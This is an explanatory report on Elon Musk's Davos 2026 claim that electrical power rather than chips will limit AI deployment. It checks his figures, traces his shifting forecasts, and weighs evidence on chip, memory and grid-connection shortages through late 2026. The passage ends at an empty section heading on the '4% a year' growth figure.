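# Elon Musk's claim at Davos in 2026 that electricity, not chips, will limit AI growth

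## What Musk said at Davos and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centers. The chips and their cooling machinery need a great deal of electricity. The largest AI data centers draw about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. The US Department of Energy equates that with the capacity of an average American nuclear plant, as Newsio (2025) reported. In the first years of the AI boom, chips were the scarce resource. On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company xAI, told the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, that electricity was replacing them as the scarce resource.

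Musk made the claim in an interview with Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock and interim co-chair of the World Economic Forum. It was a last-minute debut at a meeting Musk had for years called elitist and unaccountable, according to the Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The interview lasted about half an hour, and much of it was about robots, self-driving cars and Mars. When Fink asked about bottlenecks, naming computing, chips, chip factories and power, Musk chose power. "I think the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power," he said, in wording Fortune also printed. He added that very soon "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on".

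A limiting factor, or bottleneck, is the input in shortest supply, so adding more of any other input does not increase the number of running AI computers. If Musk was right about electricity, another hundred thousand processors from a chip maker would sit unused in a warehouse. His claim is much stronger than saying that power is expensive or slow to arrive, and if it is true, idle chips should be observable. Musk also had a financial interest in the claim, because the remedies he went on to describe were solar panels from Tesla and SpaceX, and AI satellites that SpaceX would launch.

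### The statements and their deadlines

Two public transcripts of the interview disagree in places. The World Economic Forum's transcript reads like uncorrected speech recognition. For example, Musk expects his solar factories to "take a center about three years". *Musk Speaks at WEF*, from the transcription company Rev, is cleaner and has timestamps.

The difference matters most for the growth of electricity supply. In the Forum's version, Musk puts it at "10 percent, 4 percent a year, max", which makes no sense as a range. In Rev's, Fink breaks in with "3%, 4% a year max" and Musk answers "Yeah". PPC Land reported 3 to 4 percent, while Business Today (2026) reported 4 to 5. The figure was most likely 3 to 4 percent, and it probably came from Fink, with Musk agreeing. The two versions also disagree about who said that China is building 100 GW of nuclear plants. Rev attributes the remark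 to Fink and the Forum attributes it to Musk.

| Statement | Wording in Rev | Deadline | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output will exceed the power to run it | "very soon, maybe even later this year" | End of 2026, with a "maybe" | Finished AI chips standing idle for want of power |
| New electricity arrives slowly | "3%, 4% a year max" (Fink; Musk agrees) | None | Yearly growth in electricity supply |
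| China is the exception | "China's growth in electricity is tremendous" | None | China's additions set against those elsewhere |
| Tesla and SpaceX will build solar factories in the US | "a hundred gigawatts a year"; "about three years or something" | About January 2029 | Yearly output of panels |
| Starship will become fully reusable | "hopefully this year we should prove full reusability" | End of 2026 | Recovery and reflight of both stages |
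| Space will be the cheapest place for AI | "within two years, maybe three. Three at the latest" | January 2028, or January 2029 at the latest | Cost of the same computing in orbit and on the ground |

Musk's deadlines differ in firmness. He predicted a chip surplus "very soon" and said only "maybe" about 2026, so if no chips are idle at the end of 2026, that would count against his prediction without quite refuting it. He set a firm outer limit, "three at the latest", for his prediction about the cost of computing in space. He expressed only a hope about the reuse of Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket.

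He also left some terms ambiguous. "We" in "more chips than we can turn on" might mean the United States or the whole world outside China. The wider reading is more natural because he exempted only China. He said that the Tesla and SpaceX teams were "both separately" working towards 100 GW a year of solar manufacturing, which could mean 100 GW between them or 100 GW each. Sophia Akram wrote for the Forum that the companies were "independently" working to build up to 100 GW of manufacturing capacity (Akram, in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*), which leaves the total unclear but confirms that Musk meant factories. Rev's transcript includes the phrase "of manufactured solar power", which is missing from the Forum's. Without that phrase, a reader could think he was promising 100 GW of installed solar farms every year.

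A fully reusable rocket is one whose stages can all be recovered and flown again. SpaceX's current main rocket, the Falcon 9, is partly reusable. The company had landed its lower stage more than 500 times by January 2026, but the upper stage burns up on every flight, a loss Musk compared to the cost of a small or medium-sized jet. Starship is supposed to bring both stages back. Musk expected this to cut the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100, to under $100 a pound, and his claim about cheap computing in orbit depends heavily on that reduction.

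Musk also told Fink that AI satellites could eventually scale to "hundreds of terawatts a year" (a terawatt is 1,000 GW). When a user of his social network X took this to be a three-year goal, Musk replied that it was not. According to GMT8 Press' *Musk said that the number of AI satellites launched into space* (2026), he expected launches from Earth to reach 100 GW of AI satellites a year within three to four years, but said that 100 terawatts a year would require factories on the moon and take more than ten years.

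### Power, energy and capacity

Most of these statements use gigawatts. A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses or produces electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws 1 GW for an hour uses 1 gigawatt-hour. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. "Gigawatts a year" describes how fast a factory or a country adds equipment.

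Musk said at Davos that the US uses an average of 500 GW of electrical power, which we can check with these definitions. SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026, quoted by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts US electricity production in 2025 at 4,400 terawatt-hours. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 502 GW, so Musk's figure was sound.

The distinction between capacity and average output is more likely to mislead. A power source's capacity is the most power it can deliver. Solar panels reach it only around noon under a clear sky, and at night they deliver nothing. The capacity factor is average output divided by capacity. Musk's rule of thumb for estimating the average output of solar was to divide its capacity by "four or five", which implies a capacity factor of 20 to 25 percent.

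The planned factories are to make 100 GW of solar panels a year. By Musk's rule, one year's panels would yield 20 to 25 GW on average, or 480 to 600 gigawatt-hours a day. Data centers also run at night, so turning that average into steady-state power, meaning a constant output around the clock, requires storage. If the panels carry the load for ten hours a day and batteries carry it for the other fourteen, the batteries must hold 280 gigawatt-hours at 20 GW (20 × 14) or 350 at 25 GW, before any allowance for losses, cloudy weeks or winter.

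This is 4 to 5 percent of average US consumption, which is 500 GW. If Americans installed all of a year's production from the factories, with enough batteries, it would add slightly more supply than the "3%, 4% a year" that Fink and Musk thought too slow. The plan is very large by that measure, but only one-fifth to one-quarter as large as someone would expect from comparing the headline number with a nuclear or gas plant's capacity.

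Musk applied the same rule to China. He believed that the country was installing more than 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, divided that by four, and got 250 GW of steady-state power, half of average US use. Dividing by five would have given 200 GW. The method is fair, but the comparison with the United States depends on the 1,000 GW figure, which is open to question.

His best-known illustration also holds up under a similar check. He said a square of 100 miles by 100 miles would hold enough solar panels to power the United States. By his rule, the country would need 2,000 to 2,500 GW of panels to average 500 GW. The square covers about 26,000 square kilometres, so each square metre would need 80 to 100 watts of capacity. A modern panel delivers roughly 200 watts per square metre in full sun, so panels would cover somewhat less than half the land. The calculation leaves out batteries and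 power lines, and Musk conceded that nobody would want all the panels in one place.

Growth rates alone don't show whether electricity will limit AI, because chip production and electricity supply start from very different sizes. At Davos, Musk contrasted chip production growing "exponentially" with electricity growing by 3 or 4 percent. Four percent of 500 GW is 20 GW, and a year's output of AI chips could grow by half and still need less than that. But new generation also has to serve houses, factories and electric cars, and little of it may be where the data centers are. The answer depends on how many gigawatts a year's new chips require and how many reach finished data centers in the same year.

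### From the chip to the power plant

To put an AI chip to use, technicians first mount it with others in a rack, a cabinet that also holds networking and power equipment. In a conversation with Musk that Gulf News reproduced, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said one such rack weighs about two tons. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts (MW; 1,000 MW is one gigawatt). PC Gamer's *Elon Musk warns city-sized power footprints will limit future AI development* calculated that the supporting hardware brings the total to more than 100 MW.

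Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, so the site needs enough cooling to remove it. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2, an xAI data center in Memphis. It put their capacity at about 200 MW and judged this enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's later GB200 chips. The equipment also needs a building, and xAI saved time by buying an existing warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025. The site went from an empty shell to 200 MW of cooling in under six months.

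Beyond the building come the three links that people usually have in mind when they say "electricity":

- a substation, whose transformers lower the voltage from the level of the transmission lines to one that the site can use;
- a grid connection, meaning the studies, equipment and permission that a site needs before it may draw on the public network;
- generation, the power plant itself.

Musk said at a 2024 Bosch conference that voltage drops from 100–300 kilovolts at the utility to six volts at the chip, according to New Atlas' *Elon Musk*. Some of that conversion happens inside the data center, but the heavy transformers are outside it, and utilities and factories compete for them.

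A chip needs much more generating capacity than its own power rating implies. In a February 2026 interview summarised in Slashdot's *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year*, Musk estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips require about 1 GW of generation, or about 3 kilowatts each. He included networking, storage, cooling on the hottest day of the year, and spare generators to cover for those under maintenance. On this estimate, the 20 to 25 GW of steady-state power from a year's solar panels would run 6.6 to 8.3 million such chips.

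A shortage can arise at any of these links, as it did at xAI's first Memphis site. xAI had the chips, racks and building before it had a substation and a grid connection, so it ran the chips on temporary gas turbines. Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reports that on 1 May 2025 the site was drawing 150 MW from the grid through a newly built substation. Owners without turbines have to wait for a connection. Fortune reported in January 2026 that two large data centers in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, might stand empty for years before they received power.

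The right remedy depends on which part of the power supply is short. More transformer factories help with substations, while a faster queue or new transmission lines help with grid connections. Solar panels, which Musk urged at Davos, add generation but do little for a site that is waiting for a transformer. His satellites would bypass the grid altogether, which is a large part of their appeal to him.

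Musk and Forethought also disagree about how hard a limit generation is. Musk said in the February interview that makers of gas turbines had sold out through 2030, and that only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* accepts that there are backlogs but does not consider them a fundamental limit, because manufacturers may expand and data center owners can leave the grid and combine gas, solar panels and batteries at a higher cost. The two views are compatible if they apply to different time scales. A company with chips to install in 2026 can't use turbines that arrive in 2030, but over several years more spending could relieve the shortage.

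At Davos, Musk spoke of "the rate of electricity being brought online", which suggests he meant generation, or at most generation and the grid. By August he had widened the claim. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026), he wrote that about 15 GW of the computing equipment made in 2027 would not be turned on that year. He said this was "harder than just finding power" because companies also had to build transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, chillers and networks. Chips that are idle for lack of a chiller are not evidence of an electricity shortage. Neither are chips that leave the factory in November and start work in February, since any installation takes some months. A fair test of the Davos claim has to count only chips that sit idle longer than usual because they lack power.

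### How the dates moved

Musk had been predicting an electricity shortage for two and a half years before Davos. China Daily's *Elon Musk* (2023) reports that in the summer of 2023 he expected the United States to go from a shortage of silicon to a shortage of electricity within two years, by mid-2025. At the Bosch conference in 2024 he said that chips had been short a year earlier, that voltage transformers would be next, and that in 2025 companies would be unable to "find enough electricity to run all the chips". That April he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that the availability of electricity was constraining AI, as BusinessLIVE (2024) reported. In May 2025 he described the same sequence of shortages to the broadcaster CNBC, but Newsio reports that he now expected the trouble with generation to begin "maybe by the middle of next year, end of next year".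 At Davos he kept to late 2026. IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, before a meeting of the G20 group of large economies, he warned of a deficit "as early as next year", meaning 2027.

Musk has kept the shortages in the same order, but his predicted date has slipped by about two years over three years. The mechanism may still be real, because companies that expect a shortage look for ways around it, as xAI did with its turbines, and delay it when they succeed. Even so, his dates deserve less trust than his account of the chain. His growth rates have also changed. He spoke to the G20 of chip output rising 40 to 50 percent a year and available power outside China rising 10 to 20 percent, according to the Chinese journalist Dong Jing in *G20峰会上，科技大佬盯上AI基建“电力”和“人力”瓶颈！*. The power figure is several times the "3%, 4%" he gave at Davos. Presumably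 he now meant the power that data centers can obtain, including from their own plants, rather than the output of the whole grid.

Musk's satellite forecasts, by contrast, at first moved earlier. In November 2025, at an event with Huang that accompanied plans for an xAI data center in Saudi Arabia, he expected solar-powered satellites to become the cheapest way to run AI in "not more than 5 years", or by late 2030. On 7 December he cut this to less than three years, as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Targets 1 Megaton Per Year For AI Satellites* (2025) reported, and at Davos six weeks later he cut it to two, or three at the latest. In August 2026 he made a different prediction. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026) quotes him as saying that computing in orbit would be "the only way to scale AI probably sometime in 2029", because of power and permits on land. That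 could come true even if orbit remained more expensive, provided that companies could no longer get power or permits on land at any price they were willing to pay.

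## Did chip output outrun the power to run it in 2026?

Musk's forecast for 2026 compares the electricity that a year's new AI chips need with the data center capacity that owners switch on in the same year. The electricity needed is the number of chips times the power rating of each, times a factor for the servers, networking and cooling around them. Musk was right only if this exceeds the new capacity by more than ordinary installation delays can explain, and if a lack of power is the cause.

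### How much power a year's chips need

Chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates most of the numbers by dividing a company's revenue by the likely price of its chips, as its *Methodology* explains. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, provided one direct check when he disclosed how many chips the company had shipped through October 2025, excluding China. The total was 4 million from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch's estimate for Blackwell is about 15 percent lower, which gives an idea of its model's margin of error.

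Those seven million chips need about 16 GW in total, as much as sixteen of the largest data centers. The Hopper chips themselves draw 2.8 GW at 700 watts each, and multiplying by 2.5 to account for everything around them gives 7 GW. The Blackwells need about 9 GW at 3 kilowatts each, which is Musk's February estimate for the GB300 and already includes cooling and networking.

Epoch AI did the same calculation for all the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold through the end of 2025. Those chips would require about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. This estimate multiplies the chips' power draw by 2.5 to get the total draw of the data centers, a factor that comes from a data center with Nvidia's GB200 racks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a factor of roughly 2, which would reduce the estimate to about 24 GW. Both estimates assume that every chip runs at its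 rated maximum. Chips rarely all do so at once, but an owner still has to secure enough power for the busiest hours.

These totals cover several years of sales, so estimating 2026 alone requires a growth rate. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026). The electricity needed to run the chips grows more slowly, because each generation performs more operations per watt, in part by using smaller transistors that take less energy to switch.

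*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) separates growth in the number of chips in leading systems from growth in the performance of each chip. Both rose 1.6-fold a year, so total computing performance grew about 2.5-fold a year, while power needs only doubled each year. Computing performance per watt therefore rose about 25 percent a year.

Newer data on the biggest single sites suggest a larger gain. Since August 2024, the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Over a year, that means 3.3 times the computing for 2.3 times the power, or 43 percent more computing per watt. Computing power can also grow faster than the number of chips, as it did with Google's custom chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which produces them, shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in its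 third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Venkat Somala and Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt improves by 25 to 43 percent a year, the electricity needed to run each year's new chips grows 1.75- to 2-fold a year. When yearly sales grow by a constant factor *g*, the next year's sales equal the total of all earlier sales times *g* − 1. If sales double every year, each year's sales match those of all previous years combined. Applying this to Epoch's totals gives a rough figure for 2026.

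| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power for all chips sold through 2025 | 24 GW | 30 GW |
| Yearly growth factor, in watts | 1.75 | 2 |
| Power for chips sold in 2026, worldwide | 18 GW | 30 GW |
| Share going to the United States | 55% | 72% |
| Power for chips sold in 2026, United States | 10 GW | 22 GW |

The higher American share comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. The lower share is a Morgan Stanley forecast that Li Jia reported in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*. The true range is wider than the table shows, because Epoch's estimates for particular chips can be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Sales in 2026 may also have fallen below the trend because Nvidia was between chip generations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not yet recognised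 any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

US average electricity output would grow by 15 to 20 GW a year at the 3 to 4 percent rate discussed at Davos. New AI chips in the country could use between half of that increase and slightly more than all of it, so Musk's worry is reasonable on these figures.

### How much capacity opened

The capacity that owners switched on is harder to estimate. *Dearth of Data Centers*, a post on an investors' forum, cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that nearly half of the 16 GW planned in the United States for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. If the rest opened on time, it would have added 8 or 9 GW, less than even the low estimate for American chips.

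The comparison is too loose to support Musk's claim, though it seems to favor it. Sightline counted plans, and a project that slips from June to November still opens in 2026. Some new chips go into data halls that opened earlier and are being filled in stages, and others replace older chips that already had power.

Installation time also makes the comparison less precise. Epoch tries to count chips that have reached the customer, and these may take more time to come online. If the delay is three months, chips delivered in the last quarter of 2026 would still be off at the end of the year, even if electricity were abundant. In a market that nearly doubles every year, about 30 percent of a year's chips arrive in the last quarter, which would be 5 to 10 GW of new chips.

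The same reasoning applies to Musk's August prediction of about 15 GW of idle equipment in 2027. Extending the estimate by a year gives 32 to 60 GW of new chips in 2027. A three-month delay alone would leave 10 to 19 GW of them off at the end of that year, so his prediction could come true without any shortage of electricity.

### Signs that places to put chips are short

Morgan Stanley has made the most detailed case on Musk's side. Its analysts warned that there was not enough power for everyone's plans and that the industry was making more semiconductors than it had places to put them, according to Bu Shuqing's October 2026 summary of a Bloomberg column by Chris Bryant (*AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*). The bank estimates a gap of 32 GW in the United States by 2028, about 34 percent of what data center developers need (EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by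 2028* (2026)). Bu describes the gap as about a third of the power that the bank's forecast of chip sales would require.

If the 32 GW shortfall is 34 percent of the power needed from 2026 to 2028, the total need is about 94 GW, and Morgan Stanley expects developers to secure about 62 GW of it. That figure includes power they generate themselves. According to Li Jia, the bank expects about 19 GW from gas turbines and engines, 6 GW from Bloom Energy fuel cells, and some from nuclear plants and converted cryptocurrency mines.

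The 94 GW total is also a check on the table. If power needs grow by a factor of 1.75 to 2 each year, 13 to 16 GW of the total falls in 2026, well within the table's range of 10 to 22 GW. More than half of the total falls in 2028, and most of the gap probably does too, so the forecast is compatible with there being enough power for every chip in 2026.

Even in 2028, a shortfall of 32 GW need not leave 32 GW of chips idle, because companies can adjust in the meantime by ordering fewer chips, sending them abroad or paying more for power. The shortfall is the gap between the power Morgan Stanley expects companies to want and the power it expects them to find. The bank expects some of these adjustments. It has lowered its forecast of the American share of world computing from 60 to 55 percent, and it warns that customers may postpone or cancel orders for memory, optical parts and power-management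 chips. It also considers custom chips more exposed than Nvidia's, because buyers who are short of power will favour Nvidia's higher output per gigawatt. But it sees no material effect on its 2027 forecasts for Nvidia and Broadcom, which would be hard to explain if a large and growing number of chips could not be used.

Morgan Stanley has sounded less worried in other statements. In November it estimated that about 5 GW of U.S. data center capacity would be delayed to 2029, and it called the resulting fall in AI shares excessive (EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving to 2029* (2026)). In Morgan Stanley's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip*, its analyst Stephen Byrd accepts that labour, electricity and political opposition are valid concerns, but calls them "more of a speed bump rather than a brick wall".

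Bu also reports that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets that they have not yet put to use. Chip prices make it implausible that these are mostly unused chips. Epoch puts the price of a GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. At Musk's 330,000 chips per gigawatt, 1 GW of them costs $12.5 billion to $16 billion, so $350 billion would buy 22 to 28 GW, about as much as the whole world bought in 2026. Most of the year's output can hardly be sitting idle, so much of the money must be in other things, such as half-finished buildings, generators and equipment that technicians are still installing, which add up to a large total in any construction boom.

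A power shortage is unlikely to produce a stock of idle chips. Amazon, Microsoft and the other big cloud companies buy servers only months before a site opens, Bu writes, because chips in storage go out of date. If a site has no power, they can order later. Electricity could therefore be the limiting factor without Musk's surplus ever appearing, and chipmakers would instead receive fewer orders.

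Owners can also replace old chips with new ones that use the same power supply, which the research firm BloombergNEF suggests as a stopgap, according to Bu. At the efficiency gains above, a chip three years newer does two to three times as much computing on the same electricity. The improvement may be greater for AI agents, programs that do long tasks on their own. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

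Smaller companies are less able to wait. Nscale, a London start-up that builds data centers, has a $44.6 billion computing contract with the AI company Anthropic. According to Nscale's filing for a stock market listing, the contract gives it only limited relief if suppliers are late. If Nscale misses its delivery date, Anthropic can end the contract without liability. Such a company could end up owning chips with no customer and no place to run them, though Bu describes this as a risk and gives no example of it happening.

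Evidence of delays is much easier to find at building sites than in chip inventories. Half of the large data center projects announced in 2026 had not broken ground, according to figures Bu cites from the market intelligence firm Currence. SB Energy, a company in the SoftBank group, has contracts for 8.8 GW of data centers, mostly for OpenAI, but only a tiny part is under construction and none is operating. Li Jia reports that a 1.3 GW Oracle project in Wisconsin may not get full power before October 2028 because the approval process for its transmission line has restarted. Two data centers in Santa Clara are also waiting for electricity (Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*).

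These cases show that places to run chips are scarce, and in Wisconsin and Santa Clara what is missing is clearly electricity. Elsewhere it is permits, skilled workers, loans or the neighbours' consent. Fortune (2026) described how many local objections, each reasonable, add up to a national constraint. An empty site is also weak evidence of idle chips, since its owner may not have bought any.

Nvidia warned in a recent financial report that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could limit its future results. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee of OpenAI's lease obligations to SB Energy is stronger evidence, because a chip company would be unlikely to take on that much risk for a customer's buildings unless it thought a lack of buildings could reduce its sales. But the guarantee makes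 up for a shortage of credit and does not add to the supply of electricity.

Several executives have agreed with Musk more directly. Huang and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, both said in the autumn that power had become harder to get than chips or memory, according to Li Jia. Both sell chips, so they have an interest in placing the main shortage outside their own industry. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is a more reliable source because Amazon both buys chips and builds the data centers that house them. "There is a power shortage," he said at Davos the same week Musk spoke, according to Quartz.

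### Signs that chips are short

A week before Davos, investors heard the opposite from TSMC, which manufactures the processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. On its earnings call of 15 January 2026, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he had asked the big cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. They told him that they had started preparing for it years before, and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC. Customers who want more chips have an obvious motive to tell their supplier this, but they were asking for more even though they would be left with any chips they couldn't power.

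Making AI chips requires logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, all of which are scarce. TSMC makes the logic, the part that calculates. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic. TSMC then packages the two by mounting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. AI companies could get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers, which use most of the rest, but they had almost no other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging.

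Packaging was the tightest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded, and the shortage moved to memory. This happened even though export controls had by then cut off Chinese buyers, because newer chips carry far more memory: Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200. In May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the machines in them. Epoch also expects the supply of logic to tighten as Nvidia's Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which would make the view of Wei's customers more accurate in 2027 than it was in January. Musk seems to expect something similar, since he plans to build his own chip factory.

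This is good evidence that a lack of parts was still holding back chip production in 2026, but it is less direct evidence about power. Chipmakers need the memory at least eight weeks before they ship a chip, and a customer who finances a production line is planning for chips that are years away. Such orders reflect how much electricity buyers expect to have, which may differ from what they actually get.

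Even so, a power shortage should reduce chip orders, and orders had not fallen. Broadcom's TPU shipments were rising steeply. In March the company expected AI revenue well above $100 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, and in September it forecast $115 billion. Li Jia reads the new figure as a sign that there is little room for further increases, but Broadcom had not lowered its forecast.

The memory shortage may also have prevented the chip surplus Musk predicted. If memory had been plentiful, chipmakers would have produced more chips in 2026, and some might well have arrived at sites without power. If the shortage eases after 2027, just as the power gap Morgan Stanley forecasts is at its widest, power could quickly become the limiting factor.

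### What prices and idle time can prove

Both sides often cite high computing prices, but these prices do not show whether chips or electricity is scarce, because a customer who rents a running processor pays for both together. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Bu writes that SpaceX rents out computing at high prices. In June, Long Yue reported in *摩根士丹利：电力短缺正成为AI的核心瓶颈* Morgan Stanley's view that slow construction gives pricing power to anyone who owns reliable, working capacity. We would expect the same evidence if chips were the scarce input.

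Separate prices for powered data centers and for chips would be more useful. If power is the limit, a data center with electricity but no chips should sell at a premium, and chips without a data center should sell at a discount. If chips are the limit, the empty data center should sell at a discount. In 2026 buyers were competing for both. They offered to finance memory factories, and they also ordered heavily from Caterpillar and Bloom Energy, which make generating equipment for data centers. At Davos, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, spoke of a "land grab of power, data centers, and GPU capacity". The shortage probably differed from company to company.

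Reports of idle chips don't necessarily show a power shortage either, because a chip can be idle with the power on. City AM's *Half of AI's most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert* relies on an estimate by Jürgen Hatheier of Ciena, a maker of network equipment. He said that even in highly optimised data centers, processors spend half their time waiting for data. More electricity would not shorten that wait. Ciena sells equipment to reduce it, so the estimate may be too high.

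### The forecast in December 2026

Chipmakers probably did not produce more chips in 2026 than the available power could run, judging by the evidence as of early December. Morgan Stanley's figures describe a gap that builds through 2028, although its analysts wrote as if the surplus already existed. The $350 billion of unused assets also cannot consist mainly of chips. Makers of high-bandwidth memory could not keep up with orders, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes demand for chips as exceeding supply.

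Musk's forecast was a mild miss for 2026, since he had said only "maybe" about that year and by August was speaking of idle equipment in 2027. The "very soon" part of his forecast looks better than it did in January. The heads of Nvidia and Broadcom now agree with him that power is harder to get than chips, and a large bank has estimated the size of the American power shortfall. Given Morgan Stanley's figures and Epoch's expectations for memory, 2028 is a more likely year for a real surplus of chips. Even then, because the big cloud companies buy so late, the first sign would probably be cancelled orders for memory and optical parts.

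## Why data centers in the United States wait for electricity

A company can get a new AI data center running in about a year, but the energy infrastructure to power it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. A decade is a bad case, and figures for power plants, which go through a similar process, suggest that three to five years is more usual for a grid connection. Most of that time is spent on studies, queues and waiting for heavy equipment, and the developer controls very little of it.

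### From application to first power

The developer first applies to the local utility for a certain number of megawatts, usually with the amount rising on a schedule as new halls open. In much of the country, the utility then deals with a regional grid operator, which runs the transmission network for many utilities. The largest operator is PJM, which covers Washington, D.C., and 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. ERCOT runs the grid that supplies about 90 percent of Texas's electricity.

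Advisers to the US energy secretary found that developers now ask for 300 to 1,000 MW or more and often want it within one to three years (eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*). One Ohio utility expects 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak (FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates transmission between states.

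Engineers then study the request by simulating the flow of power through the grid at peak demand with the new site switched on, to find lines or transformers that would overload. They estimate the cost of upgrading those parts, and the developer decides whether to continue. A further study works out the physical connection and produces another price. If the developer accepts it, the parties sign an agreement and the utility starts work. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an essay by Chris Gillett, gives a median of 34 months from request to agreement for agreements signed in 2023. The median power plant waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005.

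The queue is slow partly because joining it costs little. Grid operators take requests in order of arrival, so developers file early, before they have customers, and sometimes file the same project in several places. Applicants have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can harm the projects behind it, because engineers may have assumed that the withdrawn project's upgrades would be built. In an extreme case described by Gillett, a wind farm's upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after a new study, when the farm was already running. Many operators now study projects in groups and divide the cost of shared upgrades among them, which makes any one withdrawal less disruptive.

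Who pays for upgrades is often disputed. Utilities have traditionally recovered the cost of large power lines from all their customers, at rates that regulators approve. They increasingly want security from data centers in advance: deposits, bank letters of credit, or a promise to pay for power whether or not the site uses it. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), says that Switch, a data center company, arranged a letter-of-credit facility worth several billion dollars for this purpose in 2026. It adds that many utilities pay no penalty if they deliver late. Some developers have taken their complaints to FERC. Utility Dive (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was contesting service agreements in Wisconsin, and that another developer, PowerHouse Hillwood, had accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to stop a project.

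The utility also has to obtain the equipment, mainly large transformers and high-voltage breakers (switches that cut off a faulty circuit). Manufacturers now take three to four years to deliver the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, up from about 18 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case for a data center, in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because the equipment isn't available sooner.

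Energizing, the last step, happens in stages as the site increases its load, and it carries risks for everyone else on the network. 404 Media reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data center suddenly disconnected from PJM's grid. Texas has begun to require detailed computer models of large sites' electrical behavior, and equipment that keeps the sites connected through brief voltage dips, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

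| Step | Recent waiting time |
|---|---|
| Putting up the data center | About 1 year |
| Application and studies, up to a signed agreement | 34 months (median, 2023) |
| Upgrades and construction after the agreement | Roughly 21 months (55 minus 34) |
| Large transformers, from order to delivery | 3 to 4 years for power plants |
| Energizing | In stages, as equipment arrives and halls open |

The rows overlap, since a utility can order a transformer before the last study is finished. The 21 months is a rough figure because the two medians describe different groups of projects. Even so, the studies alone take nearly three times as long as construction.

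### Checking the "4% a year"

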